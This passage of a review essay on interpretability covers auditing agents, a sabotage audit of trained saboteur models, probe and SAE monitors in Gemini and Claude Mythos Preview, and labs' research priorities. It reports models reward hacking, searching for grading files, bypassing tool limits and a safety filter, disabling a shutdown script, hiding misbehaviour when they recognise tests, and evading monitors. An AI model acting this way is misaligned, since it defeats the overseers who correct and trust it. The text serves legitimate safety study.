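| Having the model write the user's side of a chat, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

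The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Plain-text completion works because a model that continues raw text may output things it has learned not to output in a chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that had a hidden scepticism of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features about AI governance and criticism of government pointed it in the right direction. With each of two tools that do not use activations, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

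In another case, the agent missed a useful clue from the SAE tool. The model it was auditing cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The tool showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. A more capable agent might have made the connection. The tool was also limited, since it showed features from only one layer on 50 general prompts.

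The models' training affected the results as much as the choice of tool. The researchers trained some models on documents that described the hidden behaviour, and others on conversations that contained examples of it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but lowered it by more than three points on models with stronger training against confessing. The difficulty of auditing a production model is unknown, because nobody knows which group it would resemble.

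The agents are cheap to run. Testing one tool on all 56 models, 16 times each, takes 896 investigations and about 22 million tokens of agent output. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $225, not counting the text the agent reads or the computing for the models under study. People cost more, because someone has to test the agent's ten guesses, and at most a few are right.

Newer tools give auditors sentences to read instead of lists of features. Natural language autoencoders explain an activation in writing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these explanations help with auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint had misled the model or catching the model making something up. The explanations can contain false claims, which a reader would have to check, and the researchers found ways to reduce them. Every score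 improved early in training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse.

### How much human checking remains

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of its own procedure for auditing models before release. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

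He identified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model. He would have had at most 3.4 seconds per conversation if he had read them all, so he read those the agent had scored as most concerning. A category for bizarre behaviour was especially useful.

The agent's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores and summaries for individual conversations were almost always right, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of them. All five models also behaved somewhat badly in other ways, which made the saboteurs hard to distinguish from the harmless models by their averages. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

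Two hours of expert time for five models is far less than reading a dictionary takes, but the audit looked only for sabotage, in models that had not been trained to hide it. One sabotaging model mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. A model that concealed its aims, or behaved well whenever it recognised a test, could leave no suspicious conversations for the agent to rank or a person to read.

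## Interpretability in production: monitoring during training and deployment

An audit before release evaluates a finished model on a sample of its conversations. A monitor checks a model while it trains or serves users, looking for signals chosen in advance, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. It doesn't have to explain how the model works, so it needs far less preparation than the mapping projects in earlier sections. But a monitor on live traffic has to run on every token, so it uses computing power for as long as the model is in use.

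### What a monitor adds to each token

On an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe takes about 8,000 FLOPs. Encoding the same activation into a million features takes about 8.6 billion, roughly half of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs for its whole forward pass. For a model with P parameters, the comparison is:

SAE encoder ÷ forward pass ≈ F × D ÷ P

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the amounts are as follows.

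| What reads each token | FLOPs per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| 100 chosen SAE features | about 820,000 | 0.005% |
| SAE with 16,384 features | 134 million | 0.8% |
| SAE with 262,144 features | 2.1 billion | 13% |
| SAE with 1,048,576 features | 8.6 billion | 54% |
| Second model of the same size | 16 billion | 100% |
| SAE with 33,554,432 features | 275 billion | 1,700% |

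These figures are for one layer. The SAE's share of the computation falls in larger models. In a dense model with 300 billion parameters and activations of 16,384 numbers, the million-feature encoder would add about 6 percent, though a model of that size would also need a wider dictionary.

A developer who already knows which features to watch can skip most of the encoder. In SAEs that give each feature its own threshold, a feature's activation depends only on its own dot product, so watching 100 features takes 100 dot products. This shortcut doesn't work exactly for TopK SAEs, where the program has to compute every feature to find the strongest. With per-feature thresholds, running a few SAE features takes almost as little computing power as running a few probes. Training the dictionary and finding the features beforehand take much more computing power and expert time.

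### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Both can run with little compute, so the choice between them depends on how well they detect what the developer cares about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared them on the practical task of recognising when a user asks the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful.

The classifiers' training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model past its safety training, and some harmful-looking prompts were made harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

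The team expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that hold only in the training data. A classifier limited to a few readable features should be less likely to pick up such patterns.

The linear probe's chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training prompts and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Classifiers with about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

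Part of the reason is that the SAE loses relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a very good SAE would have no small set of features for it. They could not tell how much each cause contributed.

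The SAE did help in another way. A feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two training sets, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe. They could perhaps have found the problem without an SAE by reading the texts that a probe scored highest.

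One task is limited evidence, and Smith and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse that found a slight advantage for SAEs. But most other comparisons did not favor SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly seemed to win at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong alternative.

### Probes in Gemini

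Google DeepMind has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the text that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble those of security staff defending their own systems and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions.

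A probe needs only activations that the monitored model has already computed. The alternative is to have another language model classify every prompt, which can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the one it monitors.

Most of the work went into making the probes reliable on kinds of text missing from their training data, especially long prompts. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 ask for malware and score 5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.97, so a probe that flags anything above zero lets the prompt through.

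Training on long prompts is one solution, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised training costs more than tenfold because the activations take so long to move through memory. They instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One design takes the highest score in the prompt from each of several scoring units. Another computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, which would be 5 in the example above.

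The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their low cost also let the team train many copies from different random starting weights and keep the best. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose and refine programs, found a probe design that beat the standard ones, so some of the experts' work can be automated.

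Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining the two kinds of monitor in a cascade:

1. If the probe's score is below a lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
2. If the score is above an upper threshold, the system treats it as an attack.
3. If the score falls in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

A cascade of this kind had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If monitoring everything with Flash doubled the cost of serving a model of the same size, the cascade would add about 2 percent. Sending 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

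Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their probing techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts, and that multi-turn conversations remain a problem. The probes also monitor only what the user writes, and their main tests covered only cyberattacks. Detecting each additional kind of misuse requires its own labelled examples, including harmless ones that look suspicious.

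### Watching Claude Mythos Preview during training

A monitor in deployment may have to act before the model answers. During training, developers can sample the model's behaviour and analyse it later, so they can use slower tools and wider dictionaries. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it described in 2026, and reports in the model's system card that this was its first use of the method at such a scale.

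The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used a snapshot from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. The monitoring then worked as follows:

1. An automated program wrote pairs of contrasting texts for a list of concepts and found the features that matched each one. The list included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers added features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
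2. At intervals, they sampled transcripts of the model's training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that activation was as high as the top 1 percent in a comparison set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers removed groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it.
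5. They filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic's account gives neither the number of transcripts nor the hours that people spent, so the figures here are hypothetical. For a sample of a million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, running a million-feature encoder on activations of 4,096 numbers would take about 48 GPU-hours on H100s at half their peak speed. If the sample resembles the comparison set, each feature would flag 10,000 transcripts, and a person spending five minutes on each would need about 830 hours to read them. With 50 features whose flags were independent, about 40 percent of the sample would have at least one flag. The method is therefore practical only because Claude does the sorting.

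The system card gives three examples of what the researchers found. In one, the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored, and found files with the grading criteria. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while it searched. In another, the model had to do a task in a web browser, decided its tools were not enough, and used an application finder to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active.

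The third came from a mistake by the developers. The task involved deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic worried that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The feature pointed to a fault in the training task that developers would probably have missed if they had checked only the result.

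In the other two cases, the suspicious actions were plain in the transcript, so a language model reading the text might have caught them too. Anthropic presents the examples as case studies and does not compare the method with having Claude read everything. Features can still add information that the text lacks. In a session outside this monitoring, the model wrote a workaround for a safety filter that had blocked it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text did not mention hiding anything. Written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate, so its intentions were still debatable even with two internal tools.

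A strongly active feature does not show that the model is about to misbehave. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched for passwords and keys that it had not been given. When the researchers strengthened its feature for "unsafe and risky code", it mostly stopped searching, often because it refused to go on. The feature seems to represent both the risky act and the idea that it is bad. Reviewers therefore have to read what the model did after a flag.

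Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had exposed, but it never used the features' activations as a training signal. If it had rewarded the model for keeping a deception feature inactive, the model might have learned to deceive without activating the feature, and the monitor would have stopped working. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training and monitoring processes.

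The system card also describes a probe that needed little computing power but did poorly. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model recognised a test without saying so. Its main tool was a model that turns activations into written descriptions, of the kind that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of its turns in automated audits, mostly without mentioning it, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real work inside the company, the figure was 0.3 percent. The probe, built from artificial prompts that did or did not announce a test, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the written descriptions. DeepMind had thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests, but nobody can label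 with certainty the moments when a model suspects a test without saying so.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its main goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues proposed that researchers should pick a concrete safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge progress by results on a measurable task.

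The team gave several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming or recognising when they are being tested. Most existing techniques struggled with this behaviour because it appears in large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. The team was also disappointed with what the ambitious work had achieved, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly improving the balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features, and concluded that it would have learned more from practical tests like the one on harmful requests.

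When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better despite the effort put into them.

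In DeepMind's other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Without examining the model's internals, the team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. After the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

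Cost was one of the team's reasons, but a minor one. In the Gemini case, the team started with the written reasoning partly because methods that use a model's internals "were expensive to apply to frontier models". It saw no sign that building networks to be interpretable from the start would become cheap enough for such models. It also decided that SAEs did not justify how much the field was investing in them, mainly because they were less useful than hoped. Earlier in 2025, Smith and colleagues had also weighed cost against benefit, suggesting that a somewhat worse SAE might be worthwhile if it avoided much of the up-front cost of training.

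### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the ambitious goal of fully breaking a model into understandable parts and describing how they produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, but continues some basic science, including new ways to describe how models think at different levels of detail.

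Jack Lindsey first argues that monitors that read activations become more important as more of a model's thinking happens only in its activations. Developers currently rely heavily on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, and the team worries that this will become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

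Lindsey also mentions models that have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is a natural tool for this. These arguments concern the urgency and usefulness of interpretability more than the price of computing.

Expert time limits what a company can do at once, though, because people investigating an incident cannot map circuits at the same time. In a post shortly before Lindsey's, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

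### The case for continuing the ambitious work

Amodei made the best-known case for urgency in a 2025 essay, arguing that recent advances had raised the possibility of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. On this view, research that takes many years has to start early to meet that deadline. The same deadline can also be a reason to favor shorter projects. DeepMind's team gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five years, and therefore prefers work that can produce useful results in that time.

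One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can almost never foresee how a major breakthrough will help, and gave the example of Newton trying to predict how mechanics would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected curiosity and thinks some researchers should work this way, but it expects that too many already prefer to.

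*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues that practical tests compare researchers who use a model's internals with people who only use prompts and so avoid the extra work. The projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. This is a fair warning, but a developer with a limited budget still has good reason to prefer the cheaper method when both work equally well.

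General maps of a model's features also remain useful in practice because probes detect only what someone has named in advance. DeepMind's team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview depended on a dictionary of features. Some features on its watch list came from what researchers happened to notice in transcripts, so no one could have trained probes for them in advance.

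The ambitious work may also now take fewer resources, if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable without a dictionary. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

DeepMind was disappointed in the ambitious programme partly because of dictionaries and their reconstruction errors. These would matter less if neurons turn out to be good enough units, but DeepMind's other objections would remain. Networks would still compensate for removed parts, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Most circuit studies have explained the choice of a single next token, and a model that works for hours, calls tools and samples its own text makes far more decisions than that.
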